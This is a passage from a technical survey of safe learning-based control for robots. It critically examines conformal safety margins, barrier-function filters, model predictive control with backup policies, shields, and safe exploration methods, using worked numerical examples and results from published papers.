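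Raising α(k) selects a lower-ranked score and shrinks the interval. Zhou and colleagues write the opposite in their 2026 paper, that an increase results in "a larger prediction region". They describe the effect correctly in their 2025 paper, and the equation is right in both, so this is probably a slip in the text.

Gibbs and Candès tested the update on stock-market volatility and on county results from the 2020 US election, with a target miss rate of 10% and η = 0.005. With a fixed level, the intervals missed far too often at times, for example on Fannie Mae shares during the 2008 financial crisis. With the adaptive level, the miss rate stayed close to the target. These forecasts do not affect what happens next, but a safety filter's interval does, because the filter uses it to choose the action.

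### Simulations with the conformal margin

Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested the conformal margin on two systems, each with three kinds of residual model. A mobile robot had to stay outside a circle of radius 0.6, with α = 0.05 and episodes of 300 steps. A pendulum had to stay within limits on its angle and angular velocity, while its nominal model overstated both mass and length by 20%. For each model, they ran 10 learning processes of 50 episodes and recorded the lowest h in each. The table gives the mean and spread of these values.

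| System | Exact GP | Random features | Quadrature features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mobile robot | 0.021 ± 0.006 | 0.008 ± 0.002 | 0.009 ± 0.003 |
| Pendulum | 0.34 ± 0.1 | 0.017 ± 0.007 | 0.009 ± 0.005 |

The paper reports that h stayed positive throughout. For the mobile robot, a value of 0.008 means the robot came within about 0.007 of the circle. The process noise had a standard deviation of 0.01 in each direction at every step, so this left very little room. The pendulum stayed much further from its limits with the exact GP than with either set of features. The choice of model can therefore affect how cautiously the system behaves, even though the conformal calculation works with any model.

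The July 2026 paper uses control-affine features and a larger safety test, with 100 simulated runs on each system and α = 0.02. A run counts as safe only if h stays positive through all its training episodes. The quadrotor's constraint covers its height and vertical velocity. Both filters use κ = 0.7.

| System and method | Runs without a violation | Lowest h in a run |
|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole, no constraint | 0% | −1.69 ± 1.18 |
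| Cart-pole, barrier without margin | 19% | −0.013 ± 0.015 |
| Cart-pole, barrier with conformal margin | 100% | 0.042 ± 0.014 |
| Quadrotor, no constraint | 0% | −0.26 ± 0.03 |
| Quadrotor, barrier without margin | 0% | −0.029 ± 0.006 |
| Quadrotor, barrier with conformal margin | 98% | 0.01 ± 0.026 |

The barrier alone prevented nearly all of the overshoot. For a cart at rest, an h of −1.69 corresponds to position 4.1, far beyond the limit of 2.5, while −0.013 corresponds to 2.516. The margin then removed the small violations that remained. (The method without a constraint, LC³, also uses ordinary random features, so the first comparison changes the model as well as the filter.)

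In another test, the quadrotor had to follow a figure-eight while keeping its height between 1.4 and 2.6. The filtered learner stayed inside the safe set and followed the path more accurately than LC³, which left the safe set.

The experiments show that the filter needs some margin, but not that conformal prediction is needed to choose its size, because they include no fixed margin for comparison. If the same error recurs at every step, a filter without a margin settles at h = −error/κ. By this rough calculation, a constant margin of 0.04 would have covered the cart-pole's violations to within three standard deviations. But an engineer would have had to know that number beforehand, whereas the conformal method found a suitable one from the data.

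The spread in the last row is also odd. If the lowest values were normally distributed with mean 0.01 and standard deviation 0.026, about 35% of runs would have violated the constraint, but only 2% did. A few runs must therefore lie far from the rest. These could be two failures at about −0.17, nearly six times as deep as the average violation without a margin, or a few unusually cautious runs.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that the method keeps the failure probability within α = 0.02. But α limits the probability of failure at a single step, whereas the 98% counts whole training runs. If a run consisted of ten episodes of 200 steps, two failed runs in a hundred could mean as little as one violation per 100,000 steps. The system was thus far safer than α requires, and the agreement between 98% and 1 − α is a coincidence. (A hundred runs also leave considerable statistical uncertainty about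 the 98%.)

### The theorem behind the margin

Both papers by Zhou and colleagues state essentially the same theorem, that enforcing G(x, u) ≥ S satisfies the barrier condition with probability at least 1 − α. (The printed implication runs from the probability to the inequality, but the proof is for the direction given here.) The proof relies on the claim that adaptive conformal prediction gives an interval that contains the true value with probability at least 1 − α at the current step. If that were true, the theorem would follow immediately.

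However, the distribution-free result that Gibbs and Candès prove for the adaptive method concerns the average miss rate over many steps. It follows from adding up the updates. After T steps,

α(T+1) = α(1) + η Σ_k (α − e(k)),

which rearranges to

average of e(k) − α = (α(1) − α(T+1)) / (ηT).

The working level can never leave the range from −η to 1 + η. Once α(k) falls below zero, the interval is infinite, so it cannot miss and the next update raises α(k). Once α(k) exceeds 1, the interval is empty, so it always misses and the next update lowers α(k). Hence

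|average of e(k) − α| ≤ (max(α(1), 1 − α(1)) + η) / (ηT).

For 200 steps with η = 0.01 and α(1) = α = 0.02, the right-hand side is 0.99/2 = 0.495. The bound is therefore useless for safety, because it allows an average miss rate of up to 51.5%.

The same proof gives a much better result in the direction that matters. The 0.495 comes from the possibility that α(k) rises to 1 + η, which happens only if there are too few misses. For too many misses, the relevant limit is the lower one, −η, and the average satisfies

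average of e(k) ≤ α + (α(1) + η) / (ηT).

This is 0.035 for 200 steps, or at most 7 misses.

| Steps | Average miss rate permitted by the published bound | By the one-sided bound |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 51.5% | 3.5% |
| 2,000 | 7.0% | 2.15% |
| 10,000 | 3.0% | 2.03% |

The rows for longer runs apply only if α(k) carries over from one episode to the next. If it is reset at the start of each episode, the 200-step figures apply to every episode. The 2026 paper gives neither η nor the episode length, so we cannot calculate the bound for its experiments.

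The one-sided bound relies on infinite intervals, which leave a filter with no admissible action. With 200 past scores and the rank formula above, two misses in quick succession lower α(k) from 0.02 to 0.0004 and raise the required rank to 201. No score has that rank, so the interval becomes infinite for about 23 steps, or nearly half a second at 0.02 seconds per step. The optimisation in both papers has no slack variable, so it would have no solution during that time. A controller could use the largest past score instead and keep operating, but the proof would no longer apply.

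A smaller η makes infinite intervals rarer but weakens the bound. With η = 0.001, the one-sided bound permits 25 misses in 200 steps.

An interval can have the correct average miss rate in the long run and still be unreliable at a given step. For example, an interval that was infinite at 49 of every 50 steps and empty at the fiftieth would have an average miss rate of exactly 2%, but it would be certain to miss at every fiftieth step. The misses could also all occur near the wall, where they are most likely to cause a violation.

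Gibbs and Candès do have a stronger result about single steps. It bounds the mean squared difference between the miss probability at one step and α by

(L(1 + η)/η) × drift + Lη/2.

The drift is how much the working level needed for exactly the right coverage changes per step, on average, and L limits how fast the miss probability changes with the working level. In the ideal case of L = 1 and no drift, η = 0.01 gives a bound of 0.005, which corresponds to a typical difference of 7 percentage points. With a target of 2%, the miss probability could therefore be 9% at some steps. Reducing η shrinks the second term but enlarges the first whenever there is drift.

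This result also assumes that the model and calibration scores are fixed and that the environment changes independently of the intervals. A learning controller does not meet these conditions. Even if the miss probability were at most 2% at every step, that would not guarantee the same bound over a whole trajectory.

### Choosing the action by the interval

The filter uses the interval to choose actions, which changes the distribution of later scores. A narrow margin lets the cart go closer to the wall, where the model may have little data and make larger errors. When outcomes fall outside the interval, the margin widens and the cart stays further away. The model has more data there, so its errors shrink, the margin narrows, and the cart returns to the wall. The scores collected in the middle of the track are then a poor guide to the next error.

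Selection also matters within a single step. Suppose the proposed action fails the test and the filter considers ten alternatives, all of which would narrowly violate the barrier condition. If the model's errors are symmetric, each alternative has a 1% chance of an error optimistic enough to pass a test based on a 98% interval. If the errors are also independent, there is a 9.6% chance that at least one alternative passes. The filter is prone to this form of model exploitation because it looks for an action at the edge of what the model predicts is safe.

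The effect is probably smaller for the cart-pole in the 2026 paper. With a control-affine model, the state prediction errors for all possible forces lie approximately on a straight line, so different forces give few independent chances of an optimistic error.

Both effects invalidate the step in the theorem that gives each chosen action a coverage probability of 1 − α. The bound on the long-run average still holds, because it applies to any sequence of scores, including one that the controller influences. A uniform GP bound avoids the selection problem because it covers every action at once, but it requires a valid kernel and norm bound.

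Conformal prediction can also give a guarantee for whole episodes once learning has stopped. If the model, policy and margin are frozen and the starting states always come from the same distribution, episodes are exchangeable even though the steps within them are not. The score for an episode is its largest one-step error. Suppose the engineer runs 49 episodes and deploys the controller only if every score is within the frozen margin. The probability that all 49 pass and the next episode exceeds the margin is at most 1/50, because the new score would have to be the largest of the 50. If the engineer changes the margin after seeing the scores, the filter behaves differently, and the 49 episodes are no longer exchangeable with the next one. The argument also doesn't apply during training, because the model and policy change after every episode.

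## Constraining whole trajectories by planning, backup policies and policy training

With a barrier function, the controller has to look only one step ahead, but the designer must first find a function for which an admissible action always exists. Without one, the controller has to consider whole trajectories. Before every action, it can either plan a safe trajectory or check that a trusted controller could still bring the system back to safety. A third option is to train a policy in advance inside the learned model until it rarely violates the safety constraint in that model.

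### Planning with tightened constraints

*Model predictive control* (MPC) plans a short sequence of actions, executes only the first, measures the new state and plans again. In chance-constrained MPC, the controller predicts a set or distribution of states for each step of the plan, using one of the methods for carrying model error forward. It tightens the safety limit at each step by a margin that covers the spread of the prediction. It then looks for the actions with the best predicted performance that meet the tightened limits.

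Suppose we know the one-variable cart's residual exactly and its process noise has a standard deviation of 0.02 per step. With a failure probability of 0.02 for each step, the margins for the first three steps are 0.041, 0.058 and 0.071. The third planned position can therefore be at most 0.929. After the cart moves once and we measure its position, that same point in time is only two steps away, so its limit rises to 0.942.

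With several state variables, a limit usually has the form aᵀx ≤ b, where a holds one weight per variable. If the predicted state has mean m and covariance matrix Σ, the tightened limit is

aᵀm + z √(aᵀΣa) ≤ b,

where z is 2.05 for a failure probability of 0.02. Koller and colleagues use almost the same formula for their ellipsoids. The centre of the ellipsoid replaces m, and a matrix Q that describes its shape replaces z²Σ. They test the planned actions in the same way, because the feedback rule that shrinks the ellipsoids needs part of the available force for corrections.

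### Safe plans that lead to a dead end

A plan can be safe for its whole length and still lead to a state from which no safe plan exists. Suppose the cart now has a speed, which it can change by at most 0.1 per step, and its position increases by the current speed at each step. The cart is at 0.4 with a speed of 0.2, the wall is at 1, and the controller plans two steps ahead. If the cart accelerates, it reaches 0.6 and then 0.9, so the plan is safe for both steps. But after the first step its speed is 0.3, and even if it brakes fully from then on, it reaches 0.9 and then 1.1, which is past the wall.

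A planner is *recursively feasible* if the existence of a safe plan at one step ensures that another exists at the next. The usual way to achieve this is to require every plan to end in a *terminal safe set*, from which a known *backup policy* keeps the system safe indefinitely. If we ignore the residual, the terminal set for the cart could contain every state in which the cart is at rest short of the wall, and the backup policy could be to apply no force.

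With this requirement, a cart following a two-step plan from 0.4 has to brake at both steps, which stops it at 0.7. With a three-step plan, the cart can coast for one step before braking, which stops it at 0.9. A longer plan therefore permits less cautious actions, although its final state is harder to predict.

Koller and colleagues do not prove that their planner always finds a new plan, because the optimisation is nonconvex and the backup policy may let the system leave the terminal set, as long as it never breaks the safety rule. They therefore keep the last successful plan. If the planner fails to find a new one, the controller executes the next action of the old plan, and once that plan runs out, the backup policy takes over.

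The safety proof works by induction. The system starts in the terminal set, where the backup policy is safe. Every later action comes either from the backup policy or from a plan whose ellipsoids stay within the limits and end in the terminal set. An old plan remains valid after the model changes because the error bound holds jointly over all stages of learning with probability at least 1 − δ. With that probability, the system never violates a constraint. Koller and colleagues contrast this with the usual guarantee of chance-constrained MPC, which covers each time step separately. Their guarantee does not weaken with time because they assume that the system has no process noise.

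### Planning for safety and for the task

A plan that returns to the terminal set within a few steps is a poor basis for optimising task performance. Koller and colleagues give the example of a racing car, which can make an emergency stop in much less time than a steering manoeuvre before a bend takes to have its full effect.

Many safety filters plan for the task alone and then take the safe action closest to the planned one, which can leave the system stuck in a state with low reward. For example, a system starts at 0 and can move by −1, 0 or 1. Position −1 has the highest reward but is unsafe, position 1 has the second highest, and all others have none. The task plan is to move to −1, and the closest safe action is to stay at 0. The system therefore stays there forever, although moving to 1 would be safe and earn more reward.

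Koller and colleagues plan two trajectories at once. The safety trajectory uses ellipsoids and must reach the terminal set. The performance trajectory is longer and uses an approximate normal distribution, as in PILCO, to estimate cost. The two must share their first action, so the controller picks the best action from which a safe return is still possible.

### Koller's pendulum and cart-pole

The first experiments used a simulated pendulum whose motor was too weak to hold it up beyond a certain angle. The learner started with 25 observations from the backup policy and tried to learn as much as possible about the dynamics without letting the pendulum fall. In one test, the learner could restart from any state that allowed a safe return. It made 300 observations for each safety trajectory length, from one to five steps.

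One-step plans soon stopped yielding new information because the pendulum could move only one step away from the terminal set. Four-step plans worked best, since with five steps the predicted final state was so uncertain that the planner became too cautious. Four-step plans also gathered the most information in a second test, which ran for 200 steps without resets. Adding a performance trajectory increased the information gathered at every plan length except one step.

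In the cart-pole task, the cart had to travel from −2 to 2.6 without passing the end of the track at 3 or letting the pole fall to the floor. Each setting was repeated six times, with eight episodes per repetition and 50 steps per episode. The baseline planned only the performance trajectory and enforced the limits through approximate chance constraints. The table compares this baseline with the full method, which used a two-step safety trajectory.

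| Performance trajectory | Failed episodes, baseline | Failed episodes, full method | Final cost, baseline | Final cost, full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 steps | 87.5% | 0% | 282 | over 1,000 |
| 10 steps | 10.4% | 0% | 164 | 661 |
| 15 steps | 18.7% | 0% | 153 | 163 |

Koller and colleagues attribute the baseline's failures to two causes. Planning five steps ahead was not enough to avoid danger. With 15 steps, the optimiser seemed to have trouble finding a plan that met the constraints, and the baseline had no backup plan. In exchange for safety, the full method performed poorly unless the performance trajectory was long. A cart that never left its starting point would have a cost of just under 1,100, so with five steps the cart may hardly have moved. (This figure leaves out a factor of 0.1 in the paper's cost formula. The reported costs must also omit it, because with it no safe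 episode could cost more than about 810.) The costs cover only successful episodes, which makes the baseline look better than it was.

The experiments do not test the theorem directly. The theoretical value of the error multiplier β was too conservative, so Koller and colleagues set β to 2, for which the proof does not hold. They also designed both backup policies from a linear approximation of the true system. An engineer with a real robot would have to design the backup policy from the nominal model and show that it works despite the residual.

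### Planning without a backup policy

Kaypak and colleagues use their ensemble of neural networks for MPC without a backup policy. Their system, PECTS, also learns the safe set, so it doesn't need a formula for it. A simulated laser scanner with 36 beams labels states near the robot as safe or unsafe, and a separate network learns a barrier function h that is positive on the safe examples and negative on the unsafe ones. The network's design limits how steeply h can change, so a small error in the predicted state causes only a small error in h.

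The planner simulates a batch of action sequences, 25 or 40 steps long, and applies a barrier condition to the expected value of h at every step. In the experiments, the decrease rate κ was 0.05. The expected value has no convenient formula, so the planner uses a lower bound, which is h at the predicted mean state minus the steepest slope of h times the total standard deviation of the state.

If a sequence breaks the condition at some step, the planner replaces its actions up to that step with those of a randomly chosen safe sequence. It finally selects one sequence, whereas a related method averages the good ones. The average of a path to the left of an obstacle and a path to the right may go straight through the obstacle.

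If every sequence fails, the planner restarts. After five failed attempts, it enters a recovery mode that drops the constraint and maximises the predicted safety margin instead of the reward. Unlike Koller's backup policy, this mode comes with no proof that it can keep the system safe.

Kaypak and colleagues also derive an *exit-probability bound*, which limits the probability that h becomes negative within K steps. Let r = 1 − κ, let h₀ be the initial value of h, and let σ bound the standard deviation that the noise adds to h in one step. For normally distributed noise, the bound is

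Pr(exit within K steps) ≤ F(r^K h₀/y, σ√S/y) + K exp(−y²/(2σ²)),

where S = (1 − r^(2K)) / (1 − r²) and F(a, v) = (v²/(a + v²))^(a + v²) e^a.

The user can choose any positive cutoff y. The first term covers many small disturbances that add up, and the second covers a single disturbance that lowers h by more than y. An earlier version of the bound required a limit that no disturbance could exceed. That version could be very conservative when the limit had to come from the range of h alone.

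We can evaluate the bound with the paper's settings for a simple wheeled robot, whose σ is about 0.0013. Even if h starts near its maximum of 1, the best choice of y gives the following results:

| Steps | Time | Bound on the exit probability |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 second | less than one in a billion |
| 100 | 2 seconds | about 53% |
| 1,000 | 20 seconds | 100% |

The bound provides no guarantee for the path-following task, whose episodes last 1,000 steps. The barrier condition allows h to lose 5% of its value at every step, so after 100 steps it ensures only that the expected value of h is at least 0.6% of the initial value, which is about as large as the accumulated noise. The true risk may be far lower, since h need not decrease as fast as the condition allows. A smaller κ would improve the bound but make the robot approach obstacles more slowly.

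The bound also requires the learned safe set to lie inside the real one and the barrier condition to hold on the real system. PECTS does not verify either requirement. Kaypak and colleagues report that it outperformed the baseline methods in simulations of two wheeled vehicles and a point mass.

### Shields

A shield also relies on a backup policy, but it lets the learner choose actions. Before each action, it predicts what would happen if the system took the proposed action and then followed the backup policy. If the system would return safely to a set where the backup policy can keep it, the shield allows the action. Otherwise, the backup policy acts.

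In the example with speed, the cart is at position 0.4 with a speed of 0.2. If the learner proposes to accelerate, the shield predicts that even with full braking afterwards, the cart would move to 0.6, 0.9 and then 1.1, which is past the wall, so it brakes immediately instead. If the learner proposes to coast, the predicted positions are 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9, and the shield allows it. With an uncertain model, the whole predicted range of positions must stay short of the wall.

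The engineer has to verify only the backup policy, which can be a simple linear controller, while the learner can be any neural network. The shield doesn't need to optimise over action sequences because it checks only the backup policy's continuation. However, it may reject an action after which another manoeuvre could have kept the system safe.

### A shield with a Gaussian process model

Goodall and Belardinelli (2026) apply this idea to unknown dynamics. Their shield predicts the recovery with a GP and moment matching, as PILCO does. At each step, it forms an ellipsoid around the predicted mean with a radius of z standard deviations. The shield accepts the learner's action if all the ellipsoids for the next N steps lie in the safe set and the last lies in an *invariant set*, which the system never leaves under the backup policy.

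The theorem gives each time step t its own failure probability α_t. If the system starts in the invariant set, and the shield allows an action only when recovery is at least 1 − α_t likely, then over T steps

Pr(no violation) ≥ 1 − (α_0 + α_1 + ... + α_T).

This again uses Boole's inequality. For a task of unlimited length, Goodall and Belardinelli suggest shares that shrink as 1/(t + 1)², whose sum is finite. With a total of 0.02, their formula would increase the radius z from 2.9 standard deviations at the first step to 5.3 at the 200th.

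Applying this theorem to the GP requires three further assumptions. The dynamics and the backup policy must not change too abruptly with the state, the GP must be well calibrated, and the predicted states must be close to normally distributed. The last assumption matters because the shield relies on the far tails of the distribution. In tests with 5,000 simulated trajectories, the cart-pole predictions mostly passed checks for normality, but the predictions for one obstacle task failed at 13 of 21 time steps. The departures from normality were small, but if α_t is 0.0001, a sample of 5,000 would contain on average only 0.5 outcomes that far out in the tail, too few to check normality there.

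The choice of radius causes another problem. The paper takes z from the normal distribution of a single variable, so α_t = 0.0001 gives 3.72. With four state variables, an ellipsoid of this radius leaves out 0.8% of the distribution, or about 80 times α_t. The radius is large enough if only one flat boundary matters, because the chance of passing a boundary 3.72 standard deviations away is 0.0001 at one time step. But recovery is defined over all N steps, and the calculation does not divide α_t among them, so the stated lower bound on safety doesn't strictly follow.

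The value of α_t is also uncertain. The paper gives 0.00001 for the main experiments, but the theoretical safety probability of 0.98 for the 200-step cart-pole corresponds to 0.0001.

Goodall and Belardinelli tested the shield on ten simulated tasks, with five runs of each method. They compared it with two model-free methods, CPO and PPO-Lagrangian, and with two earlier shields that were given the exact dynamics and ran without noise. The table shows some of the average returns, with the proportion of safe episodes in brackets. Dynamic MPS is the more recent of the two earlier shields.

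| Task | GP shield | Dynamic MPS | CPO | PPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole at a target velocity | 30.7 (100%) | 65.1 (100%) | 152 (98%) | 171 (81%) |
| Mountain car | 91.3 (100%) | 81.2 (100%) | −30.4 (99.5%) | 73.2 (88%) |
| Second obstacle course | 22.9 (100%) | 20.2 (100%) | 15.3 (94%) | 34.2 (0%) |
| Hopper | 1,000 (100%) | 1,000 (100%) | 1,005 (98%) | 624 (0%) |

At the end of training, the GP shield was safe on all ten tasks. On seven of them, it had the highest or joint highest return among the methods that were always safe. But a shield can reduce return, as in the first row, where the cart has to move at a steady velocity and the shielded learner's return was only a fifth of CPO's.

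The figures are for the end of training. Violations occurred early on, while the GP was poorly calibrated. The theorem does not rule these out, because it applies only once the model is well calibrated. Unless the engineer has suitable data beforehand, the shield therefore offers no guarantee early in training, when a learner most needs one.

The results on Hopper, a one-legged robot with 11 state variables, show how much depends on the backup policy. The shield intervened at every step, so the learner never controlled the robot. The robot earned its 1,000 points only by staying upright for 1,000 steps. Goodall and Belardinelli attribute the constant intervention to the small invariant set and the linear backup policy, which cannot stabilise a hopping motion. They designed this policy from the simulator's dynamics, as in Koller's experiments.

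Checking a recovery takes less computation than planning one but may still be slow. On the cart-pole, with 1,000 observations and a recovery of 100 steps, choosing one action took 6.5 seconds, about 300 times too long for a controller that acts every 0.02 seconds. Sampling 5,000 trajectories took 116 seconds. Shorter recoveries are faster to check but give the backup policy fewer steps to reach the invariant set, so the shield intervenes more often.

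### Training a policy to meet the constraint

A program can avoid these calculations at run time by training the policy to be safe in the model. This requires estimating how likely the policy is to violate the constraint and how that probability changes with the policy's parameters.

Polymenakos, Abate and Roberts, in *Safe Policy Search with Gaussian Process Models*, extend PILCO to limit the risk of violating constraints. Moment matching gives a normal distribution for the state at each step, from which the program can calculate the probability of a violation. If the cart's predicted position has mean 0.95 and standard deviation 0.03, the probability that it is past the wall at 1 is 4.8%. Moving the mean to 0.94 reduces this to 2.3%. PILCO's formulas also give the effect of each policy parameter on the mean and standard deviation, so the chain rule gives the gradient of the violation probability.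 The program can use this gradient to reduce the risk while improving the reward, and it runs a policy on the real system only if the estimated risk is low enough.

Goodall and Belardinelli object that this works only for a small class of policies and provides no rigorous safety guarantee. The exact formulas exist for linear policies and a few others but not for a general neural network. Moment matching also introduces errors into the estimated risk.

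Peng and colleagues instead use sampling to train neural network policies. They simulate 4,096 trajectories with the current policy and estimate the safe probability P as the proportion without a violation. This estimates the probability in a joint chance constraint directly, without Boole's inequality.

A proportion has no useful gradient, because a small change in the policy usually leaves every trajectory on the same side of the limit. The program therefore replaces the yes-or-no test at each step with a smooth function, multiplies the results along each trajectory, and averages over trajectories. If c is the distance inside the limit, the function is

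ψ(c) = (1 + b₁τ) / (1 + b₂τ e^(−c/τ)).

With the values used for a car-following task (τ = 0.001, b₁ = 1, b₂ = 0.45), ψ is about 1 for safe states, 0.94 for a violation of 5 millimetres and 0.09 for a violation of 1 centimetre. Under mild conditions, the gradient of the average approaches that of the true safe probability as τ approaches zero. Because the program has a model, it can differentiate through each simulated trajectory. In the car-following task, it reached the required safety in about 250 updates, at least five times faster than with a model-free gradient.

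### Choosing the weight on safety

Each update moves the policy in the direction that increases the reward plus w times the safe probability P. The right weight w is unknown in advance and changes during training. Let Δ = (1 − α) − P be the shortfall from the required safe probability 1 − α.

A penalty method makes the constraint weight w proportional to the constraint violation Δ. This leaves the policy permanently short of the constraint, because w falls to zero as soon as the constraint is met, and maximizing reward then pushes the policy back into violation. A larger constant of proportionality reduces the shortfall but makes training oscillate. The Lagrangian method, common in safe reinforcement learning, instead sums Δ over all past updates, so w can stay positive when Δ is zero. However, w then responds late to changes in Δ and tends to overshoot.

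Peng and colleagues recognised these as the proportional and integral terms of a standard feedback controller, such as the one that keeps a car at a set speed. They combine them:

I ← max(0, I + sΔ)

w = max(0, K_P Δ + K_I I).

The constants K_P and K_I set the strength of the two terms. The factor s limits the growth of the sum I when Δ is large, which is especially important for small α. Suppose α is 0.001 and the first policies are safe only half of the time, so Δ is about 0.5. With s = 1, I reaches 10 after 20 updates. Once the policy is always safe, Δ is −0.001, and I takes 10,000 updates to fall back to zero. During that time, the policy stays far too cautious. Peng and colleagues therefore set s to 0 when Δ is above 0.2, to 0.3 when it is between 0.05 and 0.2, and to 1 below that.

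In the car-following task, a car had to stay close behind another while keeping at least 2 metres away for 40 steps of 0.1 seconds. The combined method met the constraint without regular oscillations when the required probability of safety was 90% and when it was 99.9%. The penalty method failed at both levels with each of the two weights tested. The Lagrangian method mostly met the constraint, but it oscillated at the 90% level and earned less reward than the combined method.

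### The loss of a run-time check

How closely a trained policy meets the constraint depends on how well training converged. When Peng and colleagues varied their method's constants with the required safe probability set at 90%, six of the 13 settings ended with an average safe probability slightly below 90%, the lowest being 88.2%. Because training with a target of exactly 90% will often end a little below it, the engineer can set a higher target, or simulate the finished policy again and reject it if its safe probability is below 90%.

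The probability is also an average over starting states, so a policy that is 99% safe overall may be much less safe from an unusual start. A planner or shield instead checks safety from the system's current state. The constraint also covers only the simulated horizon, which was four seconds for the cars. Without a terminal set, a policy can satisfy the constraint and still end those four seconds in a state where a later violation is unavoidable.

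The biggest drawback is that the probability is calculated under the model, so simulating more trajectories makes the estimate more precise but does not correct the model's errors. Peng and colleagues assume that the model already exists and that errors are independent, and the second assumption can make the estimated risk too low.

Peng and colleagues also tested a policy on a real wheeled robot that had to pass a moving obstacle. They trained it to keep the required distance with 99% probability over 25 steps of 0.4 seconds. The robot avoided a collision in all five scenarios, including two in which an operator steered the obstacle to block it, though it kept the required distance only most of the time. They acknowledge that they chose the size of the noise from experience instead of estimating it, so the 99% applies to their simulated obstacle and is little evidence of how reliably the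 robot keeps its distance from a real one.

### Comparing the three approaches

| | Planning with a terminal set | Shield | Policy trained in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculation before each action | Optimise a whole plan under uncertainty | Predict one recovery | Evaluate the policy |
| Prior knowledge | Error bound, backup policy and its safe set | Calibrated model, backup policy and its invariant set | A model and a distribution for its error |
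| Guarantee in the main example | No violation at any time, with probability 1 − δ, if there is no process noise | No violation over T steps, with probability 1 − α, once the model is calibrated | An estimated safe probability in the model |

The methods differ greatly in how much computation they need at run time. The policy network in the car-following task needs about 4,400 multiplications per action. In the method of Koller and colleagues, most of the time goes into calculating GP standard deviations along the plan, which the solver repeats at every iteration. They limited the GP to 150 observations and expect that a carefully optimised version could run in real time.

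Of the three approaches, planning has the strongest theoretical guarantee, but the experiments used a smaller error multiplier than the theorem requires. Planning alone is not enough for such a guarantee. PECTS, for example, plans at every step but has no backup policy for when planning fails.

The approaches can also be combined. The policy used with the GP shield was trained on trajectories simulated with the GP, where failures did no harm. Each simulated trajectory ended at the first violation and received no further reward. This discouraged unsafe behaviour, but in at least one task the trained policy was still unsafe on its own, and the shield prevented the violations. For an engineer who already has a backup policy, this combination is probably the most practical choice if the shield can check each action quickly enough.

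## Collecting data safely

A safety margin based on model uncertainty is widest where the learner has no data. The learner can narrow the margin only by collecting data there, but the margin rules out the actions that would take the system there. A drone that has only flown slowly, for example, has an uncertain model of fast flight. Its safety filter therefore rejects fast flight, and the model never improves.

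Learners can explore safely by moving outwards in small steps, because data from one place also reduce uncertainty nearby. Suppose a cart starts each trial at position 0, receives one command u and stops at u + d(u). There is a wall at 1 and no noise. The slope of d is always between -1 and 1, so raising the command by 0.1 moves the stopping point by at most 0.2. The learner knows that a command of 0.2 takes the cart to 0.2. The wall is 0.8 beyond that point, so the learner can safely raise the command by 0.4, to 0.6. If the cart keeps stopping at the commanded position, the learner can then try 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95 in turn. With a slope limit of 0.25, the learner could have gone from 0.2 straight to 0.84.

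### What the learner must know at the start

The slope limit alone was not enough to certify any command as safe, because it does not fix the value of d at any point. The learner also needed one trial already known to be safe, and every provably safe method makes a similar assumption.

Berkenkamp and colleagues assume a policy that stabilises the system in a small region around its goal. An engineer might design this policy from the nominal model, which is usually accurate in that region. Lew and colleagues assume a controller that keeps the system within a given set of states for every possible payload and disturbance. *ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) assumes at least one policy whose expected cost is already within the limit, perhaps obtained from a simulator or recorded demonstrations.

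The learner can start with almost no knowledge of which controls are safe. *Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics* (Brogat-Motte, Rudi and Bonalli, 2025) uses the fact that if the system starts in a safe state, every control is safe for zero seconds. The learner can then run a control for a little longer each time, provided it can reset the system after each trial.

Neural network models are harder to start safely. As and colleagues consider it impractical to ensure safety with a randomly initialised network and no other knowledge. Their camera-based experiments therefore begin with 200,000 steps in which safety violations do not count. This is less than 5% of the data, but on a real robot someone would have to supervise those steps.

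### Safe regions that the learner may never reach

Suppose a cart has to cross a gap in its track. At low speeds it stops before the gap, at high speeds it jumps across, and at speeds in between it falls in. A learner that starts slowly and raises the speed in small steps will stop raising it at the edge of the dangerous range, although much higher speeds are safe. It could cross the gap only if data from slow runs were enough to predict a fast one. The optimality theorems therefore usually compare the learner with the best policy it can reach by trying only safe policies, not with the best safe policy overall.

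Stricter safety requirements can also disconnect regions of safe policies. If every path between two regions passes through policies that barely meet the safety limit, a learner that requires a margin cannot get from one to the other. A more accurate model reduces the margin needed, which may make a path usable.

Brogat-Motte and colleagues measured how much a safety limit restricts learning. They simulated a vehicle that had to stay inside a square, with random disturbances that were strongest near one point. They limited the probability of the vehicle being outside the square at each moment, and set the same limit on the probability of it failing to return to the starting area. After 1,000 iterations, they tested how well the learner predicted the safety of 1,000 controls.

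| Permitted probability | Mean squared error of the predicted safety probability |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.70 |
| 30% | 0.52 |
| 50% | 0.37 |
| No limit | 0.002 |

An error of 0.70 is close to the maximum of 1. Most of the errors are probably cautious, because the regression predicts a safety probability near zero where it has no data. With a strict limit, the learner never found out that most of the other safe controls were safe.

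### Growing a certified region

Berkenkamp and colleagues certify a region of states with a *Lyapunov function* v, which is zero at the goal and positive everywhere else. A mechanical system's energy is often a good choice. If a policy lowers v at every step from every state where v is at most c, a system that starts in that region never leaves it and eventually reaches the goal.

The learner does not know the next value of v exactly, so it uses the upper bound

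v(μ(x, u)) + L_v βσ(x, u),

where μ is the predicted next state and L_v is the steepest slope of v. For the policy's own actions, this bound must be below the current v(x). An experimental action only has to keep the bound at or below c. Suppose v is the distance from the goal, c is 0.5 and the system is at 0.2. An action with a predicted next position of 0.3 and an error bound of 0.15 might take it as far as 0.45. That action is unsuitable for the policy because it may move the system away from the goal. As an experiment it is safe, because the policy can bring the system back from 0.45.

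The learner picks the permitted state and action with the widest error interval, collects a measurement there and updates the model. It then looks for a policy that allows a larger c. Measurements near the edge of the region lower the bounds for states just outside it, so the region grows.

The theorem guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, no experiment takes the system out of the region from which the current policy can recover. After finitely many measurements, the learner has also certified everything it could have certified if it knew the next value of v to a chosen accuracy within the safe set. The number of measurements required grows with the number of state-action pairs on a grid. With 100 values for each variable, a pendulum with two state variables and one action has a million pairs, and a cart-pole has ten billion.

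The proof assumes that the dynamics are deterministic and that the learner can drive the system to any state in the region. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) object in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* that the second assumption amounts to resetting the system by hand at every time step.

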